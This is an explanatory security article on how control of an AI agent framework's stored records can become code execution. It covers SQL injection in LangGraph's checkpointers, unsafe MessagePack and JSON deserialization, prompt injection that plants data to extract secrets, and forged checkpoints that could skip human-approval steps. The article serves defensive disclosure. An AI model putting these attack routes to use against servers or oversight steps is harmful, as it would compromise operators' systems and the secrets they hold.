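# How Control of an AI Agent's Database Can Become Code Execution

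## What agent frameworks store, and how stored data can become code

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and a sequence of steps. The model produces text. The framework turns some of it into actions, such as a web search or a change to a customer's account, and passes the results back to the model until the task ends. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) say the shift from static models to such systems came after 2020. They argue that persistent context and long runs of tool calls give attackers more places to insert material, and that a small compromise can grow until the whole run fails.

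Agent frameworks keep persistent context in a datastore, which here means any database, cache or file store from which the agent reads records at run time. Some of these records affect what the server does next. An attacker who controls one of these records can sometimes achieve remote code execution, which means running commands of their choice on someone else's server.

### The records an agent reads back

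LangGraph is an open-source framework from the company LangChain. It has more than 50 million downloads a month, according to *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security firm Check Point. Developers use LangGraph to lay out an agent as a graph, in which each node is a piece of code and the connections between nodes set the order of work. As the graph runs, a component called the checkpointer saves copies of the agent's execution state, called checkpoints, to a datastore.

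LangChain's documentation page *Checkpointers* describes a graph with two nodes, A and B, that run one after the other. A single run produces four checkpoints. The first is empty. The second holds the user's input and lists A as the next node to run. The third holds A's output and lists B as the next node. The fourth holds the output of both nodes and has no node left to run. A checkpoint therefore stores both values and a position in the program.

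After loading a checkpoint, the framework rebuilds the saved state and continues from it. If a run was interrupted or paused for a person's approval, the framework resumes the unfinished work. If a developer requests a replay, the framework reruns every node after the checkpoint, including calls to the model and requests to outside services. Developers cannot easily do without checkpoints, because an agent that waits two days for a manager's signature needs some way to resume where it stopped.

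A tool definition is a record that describes a tool and specifies what runs when the model calls it, whether source code, a command, or a reference to a function. The program shows the model the tool's name and description, and runs whatever the definition specifies when the model chooses the tool. For server-side tools in Letta's framework for long-lived agents, the model receives a description of the tool and its arguments. The code stays on the server, which runs it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

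Workflow graphs can also be stored as records. In LangChain's example, the graph is part of the developer's program, but frameworks with a visual editor usually save the graph the user draws. The server later reads the saved graph, creates its components and runs them in the order shown.

Prompts and memories are text for the model. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, and the program puts it before the conversation in every call to the model. Memories hold facts and preferences from earlier work, which the program adds to the model's input. For LangGraph, LangChain recommends saving the state of one conversation in checkpoints and whatever should carry over to the next in a separate store. Letta puts all of it in one database. Letta's *Core Concepts* lists memory, message history, tool configurations and agent state among the things the framework saves automatically.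 A Letta agent can also use a tool to rewrite its own memories.

Some of these records are closer to code than others. A tool definition that contains source code is meant to be run, so anyone who can edit it can run code on the server. A prompt is never executed as code, though the model may act on it. Developers think of checkpoints as data, but loading one can run code, depending on how the framework turns it back into objects.

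### SQL injection

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. The developer writes the fixed part of a query, and the program supplies the details, such as a surname that a user has typed into a search box. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, from the manual for Psycopg, a Python library for the PostgreSQL database, uses the surname O'Reilly to show what can go wrong. Text in SQL goes between single quotation marks. If the program pastes O'Reilly between them, the apostrophe ends the text after the letter O. The database then tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command, and the query fails with a syntax error.

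That example involved no attack, but an attacker would choose the characters after the apostrophe so that the database reads a valid instruction where the developer expected the end of a name. SQL injection is a flaw that causes the database to read input as part of a query instead of as data.

The standard remedy is the bound parameter. The program sends a query with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so nothing in the value, such as an apostrophe, can change the query's structure. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, the database then always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user enters.

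However, a placeholder can only stand for a value, not for the name of a table or field, because those names are part of the query's structure. A database can prepare a search for rows whose surname field matches a value supplied later, but it cannot prepare a search for "Smith" before the field is specified. Psycopg therefore tells developers to bind only values, and Psycopg's *sql* describes separate functions for composing queries with table or field names that vary. OWASP prefers that these names come from the program's own code. Where users must have a choice, it advises developers to check the request against an allowlist of names the program accepts.

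This leaves a gap that is easy to miss in review. A search page may let users choose the field to search as well as the value. If the developer binds the value but pastes the field name into the query, an attacker can still rewrite the query through that name, even though the placeholders make it look safe.

### Deserialization

A running program holds its state as objects, such as a list of messages, a date, or a half-finished plan, which must be converted to bytes to be stored. Deserialization turns those bytes back into objects. Numbers and plain text are easy to restore, but for more complex types the loader needs information about how to rebuild the object.

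Suppose a format stores a date as three items: the name of a module (a file of program code), the name of a function in that module, and the arguments 2026, 6 and 11. To recover the date, the loader imports the module and calls the function with the three numbers. It will do the same with any module and function named in the stored bytes, and an ordinary Python installation includes functions that delete files or start other programs. An attacker who can write those bytes can therefore run such functions without putting any code on the server.

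Python's built-in serialization format, pickle, works on a similar principle. According to its manual page, *pickle*, a pickle identifies a function by its full name and contains none of the function's code. The loader imports the function's module and looks up the name. The page also warns that crafted data can execute arbitrary code during loading, so inspecting a record after loading it is too late to prevent an attack.

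JSON, a common text format, is safer. By default it can represent only basic types, not custom classes, and Python's developers write that loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run arbitrary code. But frameworks often add a step that rebuilds their own types of object from the plain data, and that step can bring the risk back. LangGraph's developers added such a step to MessagePack, a compact binary format, and Porat found that it would call a function named in the data.

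### From a record to a command

SQL injection by itself usually lets an attacker read data, and sometimes change or delete it. An unsafe loader does no harm as long as it only receives bytes that its own program wrote. For code execution through a datastore, the attacker must control a record, a loader must trust that record, and the server must carry out the resulting action with its own privileges.

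An attacker controls a record if they determine all or part of what the datastore returns. They do not need control of the whole database, or even permission to write to it.

A loader trusts a record if it acts on the contents without checking where they came from or what they will make it do. It may call a function named in the record, run source code stored there, or give the record's text to the model as instructions. Python guidance from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, says a program must verify that nobody has tampered with data on the way, even when the data has a trusted origin. Developers understandably build loaders that trust records, because the program wrote the records itself and reads them from its own database.

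How much the attacker gains depends on the server's privileges. A command started inside the agent's process can normally read the same files as the process and use its secrets, which tend to include the model provider's API key and the credentials for each connected tool. The attacker's code still runs in a sandbox such as the one Letta describes, but it can access less.

If any of the three is missing, the attack fails. A vendor can therefore stop a working attack by repairing one query, but the loader remains as dangerous as before, and an attacker who finds another way to control a record can exploit it.

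In an intermediate outcome, the attacker runs no new code but changes what the existing code does. A checkpoint records which node comes next, so an altered one could in principle make a run resume past the step where a person was supposed to approve it. An altered prompt can lead the model to use tools that the developer installed for other purposes. Xu and colleagues use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure to separate commands from content in agents. SQL injection and unsafe deserialization are older forms of the same failure. Developers can reliably separate the two in a database query by using bound parameters, but a language model receives its instructions and its material as a single stream of text.

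### Four ways to control a record

A forged row is a record that an injected query adds to the results but that was never in the datastore. SQL lets a query append a second set of results to the first, and that second set can consist of values written in the query itself. An attacker who can inject SQL into a search for checkpoints can therefore add a forged checkpoint with contents of their choice, which the program receives in the expected columns. Removing the database account's write permission does not prevent this, because the attack only reads. A later search of the tables will not find the forged row, because it exists only during the request. The attack on LangGraph that Porat describes depends on a forged row.

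Attackers can also change a stored row or insert a new one. They may do this through SQL injection, if the flaw allows write commands and the database account has permission to write, or by connecting directly to the datastore with its password. The program then loads that row repeatedly, possibly for other users, and the row remains after the vendor fixes the flaw that let the attacker in, but it also leaves evidence that an investigator can find.

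An attacker with a stolen credential doesn't need a flaw in the software. They can use an administrator's password or access key to open the normal interface, edit a tool and save it. The application checks the login, writes the record in the proper form and later loads it as usual, because the record looks the same as one the real administrator saved.

The last route is input that the application itself saves. Agents store a lot of what other people write. In LangChain's example, the user's input is already in a checkpoint before node A has run. This is usually harmless because the saved text is loaded back as text. It becomes dangerous if the software that writes the record fails to distinguish a user's text from the markers it uses for its own objects, because the loader may then build an object that the user described. Saved text can also return to the model as a memory and influence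 what it does. To use this route, an attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, or perhaps just a web page that the agent will read.

Bound parameters and allowlisted field names prevent attackers from forging rows and from changing stored rows through injection. They don't protect against a stolen password or against malicious input that the application saves during normal operation.

### An earlier case: Drupal in 2014

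Web software had the same weakness long before agent frameworks existed. Drupal is an open-source system for running websites, written in the language PHP. An advisory from Drupal (2014), dated 15 October, describes a SQL injection flaw (CVE-2014-3704) in all versions of Drupal 7 before 7.32. Anyone could exploit the flaw without an account, and the advisory lists running arbitrary PHP code among the possible results. The security team first rated the risk at 20 out of 25 and raised it to 25 once attacks appeared.

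Stefan Horst of the German firm SektionEins found the flaw, which dated from early 2011, while auditing Drupal's source code for a customer. Horst explains in *Drupal 7.31 pre Auth SQL Injection Vulnerability* that Drupal did use bound parameters. But when a query had to match any of several values, a helper function replaced one placeholder with several and built their names from the keys of the list of values. An attacker who controlled the keys could therefore write into the text of the query, even though the values were sent separately. Eleven years after Horst's discovery, LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer had a similar flaw, according to OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The checkpointer bound filter values but did not check filter keys.

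The part of Drupal that answered page requests trusted the data it loaded. Drupal's developer documentation, *Menu system*, explains that a table called menu_router connects each path on the site with PHP functions, including an access callback, which decides whether the visitor may see the page, and a page callback, which produces it. The source code in Drupal's *function menu_execute_active_handler* shows that when a request arrives, Drupal fetches the row for the path and, if the access check succeeds, calls the function named in the row with the arguments stored there. This design was practical because any add-on module could register its own pages, but it also let anyone who could write to the table choose a function and run it by visiting the page.

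Attackers understood this within hours. A week after the announcement, Acquia, a company that hosts Drupal sites, reviewed the logs of tens of thousands of sites. Most often, attackers tried to insert a new row into the router table, with 7,785 attempts in 34 hours, each against a different site. The row named a standard PHP function for writing files as its access callback, so visiting the new path would place a backdoor among the site's program files. In another 732 attempts, attackers tried to alter the existing row for the user page so that its access check would evaluate their PHP code. In 24 cases, they tried to store PHP source code in a block of page content, which Drupal would then have run. In more than 3,000 others, they tried to reset the main administrator's password or add a new administrator. Either change would let an attacker log in and use the normal interface, much as with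 a stolen credential.

Acquia had already blocked the injection for its customers and knew of no site on its platform that had been harmed, so these counts of attempts don't show how often the attacks succeeded. Even without the block, the attack that wrote a file would have failed on Acquia's servers, because the web server had no permission to write to the directory with the site's program files, a permission that the attack on the user page didn't need.

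Drupal told owners to assume a site was probably compromised if they had not updated it within seven hours of the announcement. Some owners found a patch on their site that none of their staff had installed. Attackers had added or altered a router row to run commands on the server, then fixed the flaw themselves, presumably, according to Acquia, to keep rival attackers out. Updating came too late for such sites, and Drupal advised their owners to consider taking them offline and to audit files, accounts and database contents.

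The altered user page had a simpler fix. Acquia noted that clearing Drupal's menu cache removed it, because Drupal can rebuild the router table from its modules' code. An agent's operator can restore a poisoned checkpoint or memory only from a clean backup, because no other part of the system can regenerate those records.

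## The Check Point Research chain against LangGraph

The attack on LangGraph that Porat published on 11 June 2026 combines a SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer (CVE-2025-67644) with unsafe deserialization in the code that loads checkpoints (CVE-2026-28277). It needs only one request and stores nothing, whereas the attackers who targeted Drupal stored a row in one request and made Drupal act on it in another.

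### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a support agent on its own server and keeps the agent's checkpoints in SQLite, a database that runs inside the application and stores its tables in a file. Users can look through past runs on a web page, which sends the server the name of a field to search and a value to look for. When Alice opens the page, the field is user_id and the value is alice.

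The application receives these two items and puts them into a filter, which pairs each field name, or key, with the value it should have. It passes the filter to get_state_history, the LangGraph function that retrieves old checkpoints, and that function passes it to the checkpointer. Each row in the checkpoint table stores a short piece of JSON in its metadata column. In Porat's example, the JSON contains a user, a step number and the source of the checkpoint. The checkpointer has to find the rows whose metadata matches the filter.

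To do so, it writes a SQL query that binds the value, alice, but pastes the key, user_id, into the query text, inside a quoted path that specifies where to look in the JSON. It pastes in any key this way without checking it, which is the flaw tracked as CVE-2025-67644. LangChain's developers could have avoided the flaw without an allowlist by binding the path as well. SQLite allows this because the path is ordinary text, not the name of a table or column.

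The database returns the matching rows. Each has columns for the conversation, the checkpoint's identifier, a label for the format of the saved state, the saved bytes, and the metadata. The checkpointer passes the label and the bytes to the serializer, the part of LangGraph that converts objects to bytes and back. The serializer returns the rebuilt state, and the application shows Alice the runs.

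An attacker sends the same kind of request, but with a crafted text, KEY, in place of user_id. The application accepts KEY as a field name. The checkpointer pastes it into the query, where it ends the quoted path early and makes the database return a forged row along with any real ones. This row contains a made-up conversation and identifier, the label for MessagePack, and a string of bytes, BYTES, that the attacker prepared. The checkpointer cannot distinguish the forged row from one stored in the table.

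The attacker fills in every column of the forged row, including the format label that the serializer uses to choose a decoder. LangGraph disables pickle by default, so a row with the pickle label would only cause an error. If a developer had turned pickle on, an attacker could choose it even if every checkpoint in the table used another format. Porat chose MessagePack, which the serializer accepts by default.

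MessagePack lets developers define extension types, and LangGraph uses them for Python objects. When the decoder finds one in BYTES, it passes the contents to a LangGraph handler, which unpacks MODULE, FUNCTION and ARGUMENT and calls FUNCTION with ARGUMENT. This normally restores an object that the agent saved earlier. The forged checkpoint exploits this behavior (CVE-2026-28277) by setting FUNCTION to a standard function for running operating system commands and ARGUMENT to the attacker's command.

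The handler returns the result of the call as if it were a restored object. If the call fails, the handler returns nothing and reports no error. BYTES therefore doesn't have to contain a plausible execution state. A later part of the program may well reject the checkpoint, but the command has already run by then.

The chain loads forged execution state rather than a tool definition, and it uses neither the agent's tools nor the language model. Reading the history doesn't start the graph or send anything to the model, so filters against malicious prompts would not have stopped the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to write anything to the database, so an investigator would have to look for KEY in the server's request logs, if the company keeps them.

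### Which applications were exposed

An application was vulnerable only if it ran on a server its developers managed, used the SQLite checkpointer, let users search the checkpoint history, and took the filter's keys from the user. According to LangChain's advisory, which OSV reproduces, control of the filter's values is not enough. For example, a page that lists a user's own conversations can have the key user_id written into its code, so an attacker who changes the value cannot exploit this flaw. Letting the request name the key, as in the advisory's example, or accepting a whole filter from the browser is a convenient way to build a flexible search page, but it made the application vulnerable.

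The attack also required the loader to accept any function named in the bytes. LangGraph's loader did so by default, so the developer did not have to make a second mistake.

Finally, the attacker had to be able to send the request. In its summary of the research, Check Point warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication and advises developers to put a gateway in front of it. Whether an attacker needed to log in therefore depended on the application.

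None of the published accounts estimates how many applications met all these conditions. Check Point cites LangGraph's monthly downloads, but that count includes repeated downloads by automated builds and is weak evidence of how many servers expose a search of their checkpoints. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the data security company Cyera, describes the SQLite checkpointer as a popular choice for local deployments and development environments. Many of those would have had no outside users.

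An internal tool can still be a worthwhile target. Tokarev imagines a company that lets employees review their own conversations with an agent for personnel or finance questions. An employee could inject SQL through the key and read everyone's conversations, including any secrets in them. Tokarev's account of the flaw covers only this loss of data, but with the unsafe loader that Porat describes, the same employee could also have run commands on the company's server.

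### PostgreSQL and Redis

LangChain's managed hosting service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable to the chain. Porat attributes this to the service's use of PostgreSQL. According to the advisory that OSV reproduces, customers of the service cannot configure their own checkpointer, so no request can reach the flawed SQLite code.

The SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers use the same serializer by default, according to PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), an entry about a later flaw in that serializer. A forged row would therefore have been just as dangerous to load from PostgreSQL as from SQLite, but Porat reports no way to create one through the PostgreSQL checkpointer's filter.

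Porat did find weaker spots in both. The checkpointers pasted some whole numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into their queries. Python does not enforce the types that a function declares, so an application that failed to check its input could have passed crafted text instead of a number. LangChain changed these queries to use bound parameters, but did not count the result limit as a vulnerability, because a developer would have to ignore the function's declared type. That reasoning does not apply to the filter flaw, because a crafted key is still text, which the function expects, so a type check would not have caught it.

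The third flaw that Porat reported, CVE-2026-27022, affects a checkpointer for Redis, a datastore that holds its data mainly in memory. Porat describes it as the same class of injection, with the same preconditions. LangChain gives a different account in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-5MX2-W598-339M* (2026). The flaw is in a package for the JavaScript version of LangGraph. That package inserted both keys and values into queries for RediSearch, the search feature of Redis, without escaping special characters, so an application could be vulnerable even if it let users choose only the value.

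The advisory describes how an attacker could use this to add an "or" to the query, so that a search meant to cover one conversation matches every user's conversations. This is a serious leak in an application that serves several customers from one datastore. But the advisory does not mention forged rows or code execution, and its severity rating is for a flaw that lets an attacker read data but not change it.

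Check Point's summary nevertheless says that the chain is exploitable in deployments with "the SQLite or Redis checkpointer". The technical evidence supports this only for SQLite. Porat's report builds the chain from the SQLite injection and the MessagePack loader, and calls the Redis flaw a parallel issue. The "or" in the RediSearch attack selects more stored records, but the chain depends on a record that was never stored. LangChain's advisory on the loader also covers a Python package, while its advisory on Redis covers a JavaScript one. The Redis flaw could expose users' conversations to other people, but neither Porat nor LangChain has shown that an attacker could use it to run commands.

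### Reports, fixes and version numbers

According to Porat's timeline, LangChain received reports of all three flaws on 19 November 2025. Porat may not have worked for Check Point then, because on 25 December SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Porat as a researcher at Cyata, another security company.

LangChain had already dealt with a very similar mistake. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025), dated 29 October, describes SQL injection through filter keys in the SQLite store, which is in the same package as the SQLite checkpointer. Three weeks later, Porat reported the same kind of flaw in the checkpointer. Researchers often examine related components after a flaw is published, which may help explain why several people found the checkpointer flaw at about the same time.

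Porat acknowledges that other researchers independently found both the SQLite checkpointer flaw and the unsafe loader, and refers readers to LangChain's advisories for their names. One of these researchers was Tokarev, whose report includes a timeline showing that Cyera told LangChain about the checkpointer on 3 December, two weeks after Porat did. The published advisory on the loader names only Porat's account, as the first to report it.

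| Flaw | Component | First fixed version | Advisory published | LangChain's severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpointer, Python | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpointer, JavaScript | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 18 February 2026 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoint loader, Python | langgraph 1.0.10 | 5 March 2026 | 6.8 |

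Some accounts give slightly different dates. Tokarev dates the SQLite fix to 9 December, but OSV's entry is timestamped 00:02 UTC on 10 December, when it was still the 9th in the United States. Porat dates the Redis fix to 20 February, the day *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) appeared in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, two days after LangChain's advisory.

The differences in version numbers matter more, because an operator could install the wrong update. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the Redis flaw affected versions before 1.0.1, but LangChain's advisory and the NVD record both give 1.0.2 as the fixed version. For the loader, Porat's summary, like the advisory, recommends langgraph 1.0.10, while Porat's timeline gives langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1. According to the project page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the serializer belongs to langgraph-checkpoint,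 a separate library, which may explain the two numbers. An operator should check the versions of both. Porat's timeline also misprints the loader flaw's number as CVE-2026-28227, so a search for that number will not find the right advisory.

PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) could also mislead readers, particularly users of the SQLite package. It describes the loader flaw as a problem in "LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint", version 1.0.9 and earlier, but that version number belongs to the main langgraph package. The SQLite package is numbered separately, and its releases up to 3.0.0 contain the SQL injection. Someone running version 2.0.11 of the SQLite package could therefore wrongly conclude from this entry that they were safe.

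Updating the main package alone may not be enough either. The March release added an allowlist for the loader, but by default the loader still rebuilds unlisted types and only logs a warning. A team could have remained open to the attack if it installed langgraph 1.0.10 without turning on the stricter setting and kept version 3.0.0 of the SQLite checkpointer. For most users, the December update to the SQLite package was the fix that broke the chain, and Porat agrees that it was effective.

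### How severe the chain was

Check Point calls the chain critical and warns that an attacker who controls a LangGraph server could read every past conversation, use the agent's keys and credentials, change how the agent behaves, and move on to other systems in the company's network. These consequences are plausible given what such a server may hold, though Check Point describes no actual victim.

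LangChain's advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), describes the loader flaw in much milder terms, as a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue", meaning it adds to the damage after an attacker has already broken in elsewhere. According to the advisory, an attacker must be able to write bytes to the stored checkpoints, which would already be a serious incident in most deployments. LangChain knew of no attacks and no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

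Part of the disagreement comes from how the industry scores flaws. CVSS, the standard severity scale, runs from 0 to 10 and reserves "critical" for scores of 9 and above, which none of the three flaws reaches. The higher of two published scores for the SQL injection is 7.8, which vuln.today's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint CVE-2025-67644* (2025) attributes to NVD. But these scores rate each flaw separately, and Check Point gives no score for the chain.

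A CVSS score depends partly on where the attacker must be and what privileges they need. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) shows that LangChain scored the loader vulnerability 6.8, on the basis that the attacker needs high privileges and must be on the same network or a neighbouring one. The PyPA entry that misnames the package assumes the attack can come from anywhere on the internet, and its score is 7.2.

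In the chain, however, the attacker needs only the privileges of someone who can search the checkpoint history. Changing the required privileges from "high" to "low" raises the CVSS score from 7.2 to 8.8. If the search page requires no login, the score is 9.8. Check Point's description of the chain as "critical" therefore fits an application that anyone on the internet could query, but is slightly too strong for one behind a login. The score doesn't reflect how rare such applications are, so most LangGraph users had a fair reason to be less alarmed than the word "critical" suggests.

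LangChain's central claim, that an attacker must be able to write to the stored checkpoints, misdescribes the loader. The loader acts on whatever bytes the query returns, including bytes from a forged row that was never stored. According to Porat's timeline, LangChain had received both halves of the chain on the same day in November, so the claim did not fit what the company had already been told. The claim also affects what operators do, because the advisory tells them to restrict write access to the datastore. That is a sensible precaution against stolen passwords, but it does not stop a forged row.

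LangChain's statement that no practical route existed is easier to defend as a description of March. The SQL fix had been available for 85 days, and it closed the route Porat found on any server that had installed it. An attacker would then have needed another way to control the bytes, most obviously write access to the datastore. The statement is harder to defend for "existing deployments" as a whole, because these would have included any servers that had not yet installed the December update.

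The December advisory on the SQL injection also understated the risk. It said the flaw "may not constitute a privilege escalation", since users who can choose filter keys would probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. But it also said an attacker could bypass the rules that keep one user's data from another, and permission to search a history does not include permission to run commands on the server. The advisory did not mention code execution, perhaps because the loader had not yet been fixed and describing the chain would have helped attackers.

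Both sides were therefore partly right, but about different periods. When Porat reported the flaws, an attacker could have taken control of a vulnerable application's server with a single request, and LangChain's later description does not reflect that. By the time Check Point publicly called the chain critical, the fix that blocked it was six months old. Vulnerable servers without that fix were in greater danger after 11 June, because attackers could now read how the two flaws worked together.

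## Rebuilding objects from stored agent state

In the LangGraph chain, the attacker's command ran because the loader would call any function named in the bytes. LangChain restricted its loaders in several releases between late 2025 and June 2026, but the loader in the newest version still accepts any type by default.

### Why frameworks save objects

Suppose an agent handles expense claims. In the developer's program, a claim is an object with an amount, a date, and a function that checks it against the company's limits. Plain JSON has no type for dates or claims, so after a save and a load the date would be text and the claim would be a dictionary of names and values. The next node would crash when it tried to run the check. The developer could write code to convert every type in both directions, but LangGraph makes this unnecessary by storing the name of each object's type with its values.

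Agents need this more than most web applications because the framework saves state so often. If several nodes run in the same step and one fails, LangGraph even keeps the results of those that succeeded so they don't have to run again, according to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), the project page of the library that contains the serializer. A node's code should work the same way whether its input comes directly from the previous node or from a database two days later.

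Developers store many kinds of objects in this state. In the LangChain forum post *JsonPlusSerializer does not serialize exceptions*, aecote92 described an application that saves exceptions, the objects Python creates when an error occurs.

### How the loader decides what to build

Once the loader has picked a decoder, it must find the parts of the data that represent objects and decide whether to build the type named in each. Building an object runs its type's constructor, the code that sets up a new object, so the record determines which constructor runs, even in a legitimate load.

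LangGraph's two main formats mark saved objects differently. MessagePack stores them as extension types, which are separate from dictionaries, so a dictionary sent by a user always loads as a dictionary. An attacker therefore has to control the stored bytes, which Porat did with a forged row. JSON marks a saved object by using a dictionary with certain reserved keys. A user's dictionary with the same keys looks just like a saved object unless the serializer escapes it by marking it as ordinary data when saving.

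### The JSON fallback

LangGraph normally saves checkpoints as MessagePack, but before version 3.0 of langgraph-checkpoint, it fell back to JSON if an unpaired surrogate made the MessagePack encoder fail. Surrogates are Unicode code values that are valid only in pairs. LangChain's GitHub advisory on the resulting flaw (CVE-2025-64439), *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer*, explains how an attacker could use this fallback to run code.

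The attack takes two requests. In the first, the attacker sends the agent a dictionary that imitates a saved object and names a function. If the state also contains a stray surrogate, the serializer saves the state as JSON, including the attacker's dictionary. The second request continues the same conversation, so LangGraph loads the checkpoint, treats the dictionary as one of its own objects and calls the function. The attacker may not have to supply the surrogate, since in LangChain's demonstration it comes from one of the agent's own nodes.

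This attack requires no SQL injection or access to the datastore, because the application writes the record itself. LangChain rated the flaw high severity and assumed an attacker with only low privileges. The advisory covers any application that lets untrusted data into its checkpoints, which includes most agents that deal with the public. But the attacker also has to get a dictionary into the state, so an agent that stores each message as plain text would be harder to attack.

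GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) dates the advisory to 5 November 2025, two weeks before Porat reported the MessagePack flaw. In version 3.0, LangChain deprecated saving in JSON and added an allowlist for loading it. According to LangChain's *allowed_json_modules*, the loader now rebuilds custom types from JSON only if the developer lists them, though it still rebuilds LangChain's own objects. Setting the option to True allows every module.

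After the update, the user aecote92 could no longer save and restore exceptions as before, although LangChain had told users that they would not need to change their code. A reply on the forum attributed the problem to the new restriction. Some developers using MongoDB could not adjust the list because the database's checkpointer had no way to pass such settings to LangGraph's serializer, according to MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules*, a ticket that MongoDB has since marked as done.

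### LangGrinch

Seven weeks later, LangChain disclosed the same kind of confusion in langchain-core, the library its other packages share. The flaw (CVE-2025-68664) is known as LangGrinch. According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the functions that save objects did not escape dictionaries containing LangChain's reserved key. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it only loaded data it had saved itself.

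The attacker could deliver the dictionary indirectly through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads. Those instructions can influence the fields for extra information that accompany the text in a model's response. LangChain then saves and reloads the response during ordinary work, such as streaming events to a user's screen. The advisory lists 12 ways an application could be exposed, including message histories and some caches.

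The langchain-core loader already had an allowlist, so an attacker could not name a function that runs commands, as was possible with the MessagePack flaw. But a record could refer to an environment variable, and by default the loader filled in its value. Servers often keep API keys in these variables, so the attacker could read a key if the rebuilt object then appeared in the conversation. Cyata's (2025) account of the discovery describes a route that works even if the attacker sees no output. One of the allowed classes, which connects to a hosted model, sends a request as soon as the loader creates an instance of it. The attacker could choose the address and include a secret in the request.

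Cyata looked for a way to run code through the loader alone and did not find one, but suspected one existed. It did find an indirect route, using a prompt template that could run code if the application filled it in after the loader rebuilt it.

LangChain fixed the escaping in langchain-core 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. It also shortened the default allowlist, stopped the loader from reading environment variables unless the developer enables this, and blocked the risky type of template by default. The flaw's severity score was 9.3, higher than the 6.8 that LangChain later gave the MessagePack loader, partly because the attacker needs no privileges.

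### Pickle in caches

LangGraph's caches, which temporarily store a node's output so that the node doesn't have to run again, had a more dangerous fallback than its checkpoints. Before langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0, the caches, unlike the checkpointers, used pickle by default for values that MessagePack could not save. GitHub's *LangGraph* (2026), a February advisory, warns that anyone able to write to the cache could use the pickle fallback to run code.

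The attacker could write an entry with the pickle label themselves, without waiting for MessagePack to fail. They might be able to do this if several services shared a Redis server without a password, or if other users of a machine could write to a SQLite cache file. But LangGraph uses no cache unless the developer sets one up and turns it on for particular nodes, so the flaw probably affected far fewer applications than a flaw in checkpoints would. Version 4.0.0 turned the fallback off by default.

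### The MessagePack allowlist

None of these fixes changed how LangGraph loaded MessagePack, its normal format for checkpoints. LangChain added an allowlist for it in March 2026, after Porat's report. GitHub's advisory, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), describes a setting called allowed_msgpack_modules, which can take three values.

| Setting | Types the loader rebuilds | What it does with other types |
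|---|---|---|
| True (the default) | All types | Rebuilds them too, but logs a warning if they are not registered |
| None | Built-in safe types | Blocks them |
| A list of types | Built-in safe types and exactly those listed | Blocks them |

The built-in safe types include dates, unique identifiers, decimal numbers, sets, network addresses, file paths, time zones, compiled search patterns and some of LangGraph's internal types. Building one of these has little effect outside the program. Either of the strict settings would have prevented the forged checkpoint in Porat's chain from running a command, even on a server that still had the SQL injection vulnerability.

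LangGraph can build the list itself. If developers set the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK to true, the default changes from True to None, and LangGraph works out which other types the application needs from the schemas developers declare, which specify what kinds of value the graph's state may hold. When LangGraph compiles the graph, it collects the types in the schemas for the state, the input and output, and the individual nodes, including nested types. It then adds LangChain's common message classes and gives the result to the checkpointer. In the expense agent, the list would include the claim, because the developer declared it, but not a function that runs commands.

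LangChain documents two gaps in this protection. First, LangGraph can pass the list only to a checkpointer that has a `with_allowlist` method. A checkpointer from another supplier may lack this method, in which case LangGraph may log a warning and load the checkpoint without enforcing the list. Developers using such a checkpointer have to configure the serializer themselves. Second, a developer can replace LangGraph's function for unpacking extension types with a custom hook. The hook then determines which objects are built and can bypass the list.

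Two other settings can weaken strict mode. A value that the developer passes directly overrides the environment variable, so a team should check that none of its code still passes True. Developers can also turn pickle back on, as LangChain's *JsonPlusSerializer* shows, and the MessagePack list does not cover pickle.

### Updating did not enforce the list

A developer who installed the March release and changed nothing got only the warning. During an attack, an investigator might have found a useful name in the log, but logging it would not have stopped the command. The statement "No known patch is public" in the PyPA Advisory Database entry is wrong, because langgraph 1.0.10 contains the allowlist, though developers have to turn it on.

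Ordinary use can also trigger the warning, which makes it easy to ignore. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a forum user, sog, quoted one from an application that was already running the patched library. The warning was that loading one of the application's own types "will be blocked in a future version". Sog had tried to silence it with an environment variable that does not exist. According to a reply, LangGraph reads only the strict-mode variable, and only once, when the program imports the library.

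LangChain has not yet released that version. It published langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2 on 14 November 2026, more than eight months after the advisory, and the project page still carries the warning: "By default the serializer allows any Python type found in checkpoint data". Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, lists no newer version of the library by 20 November and no change to this default that month.

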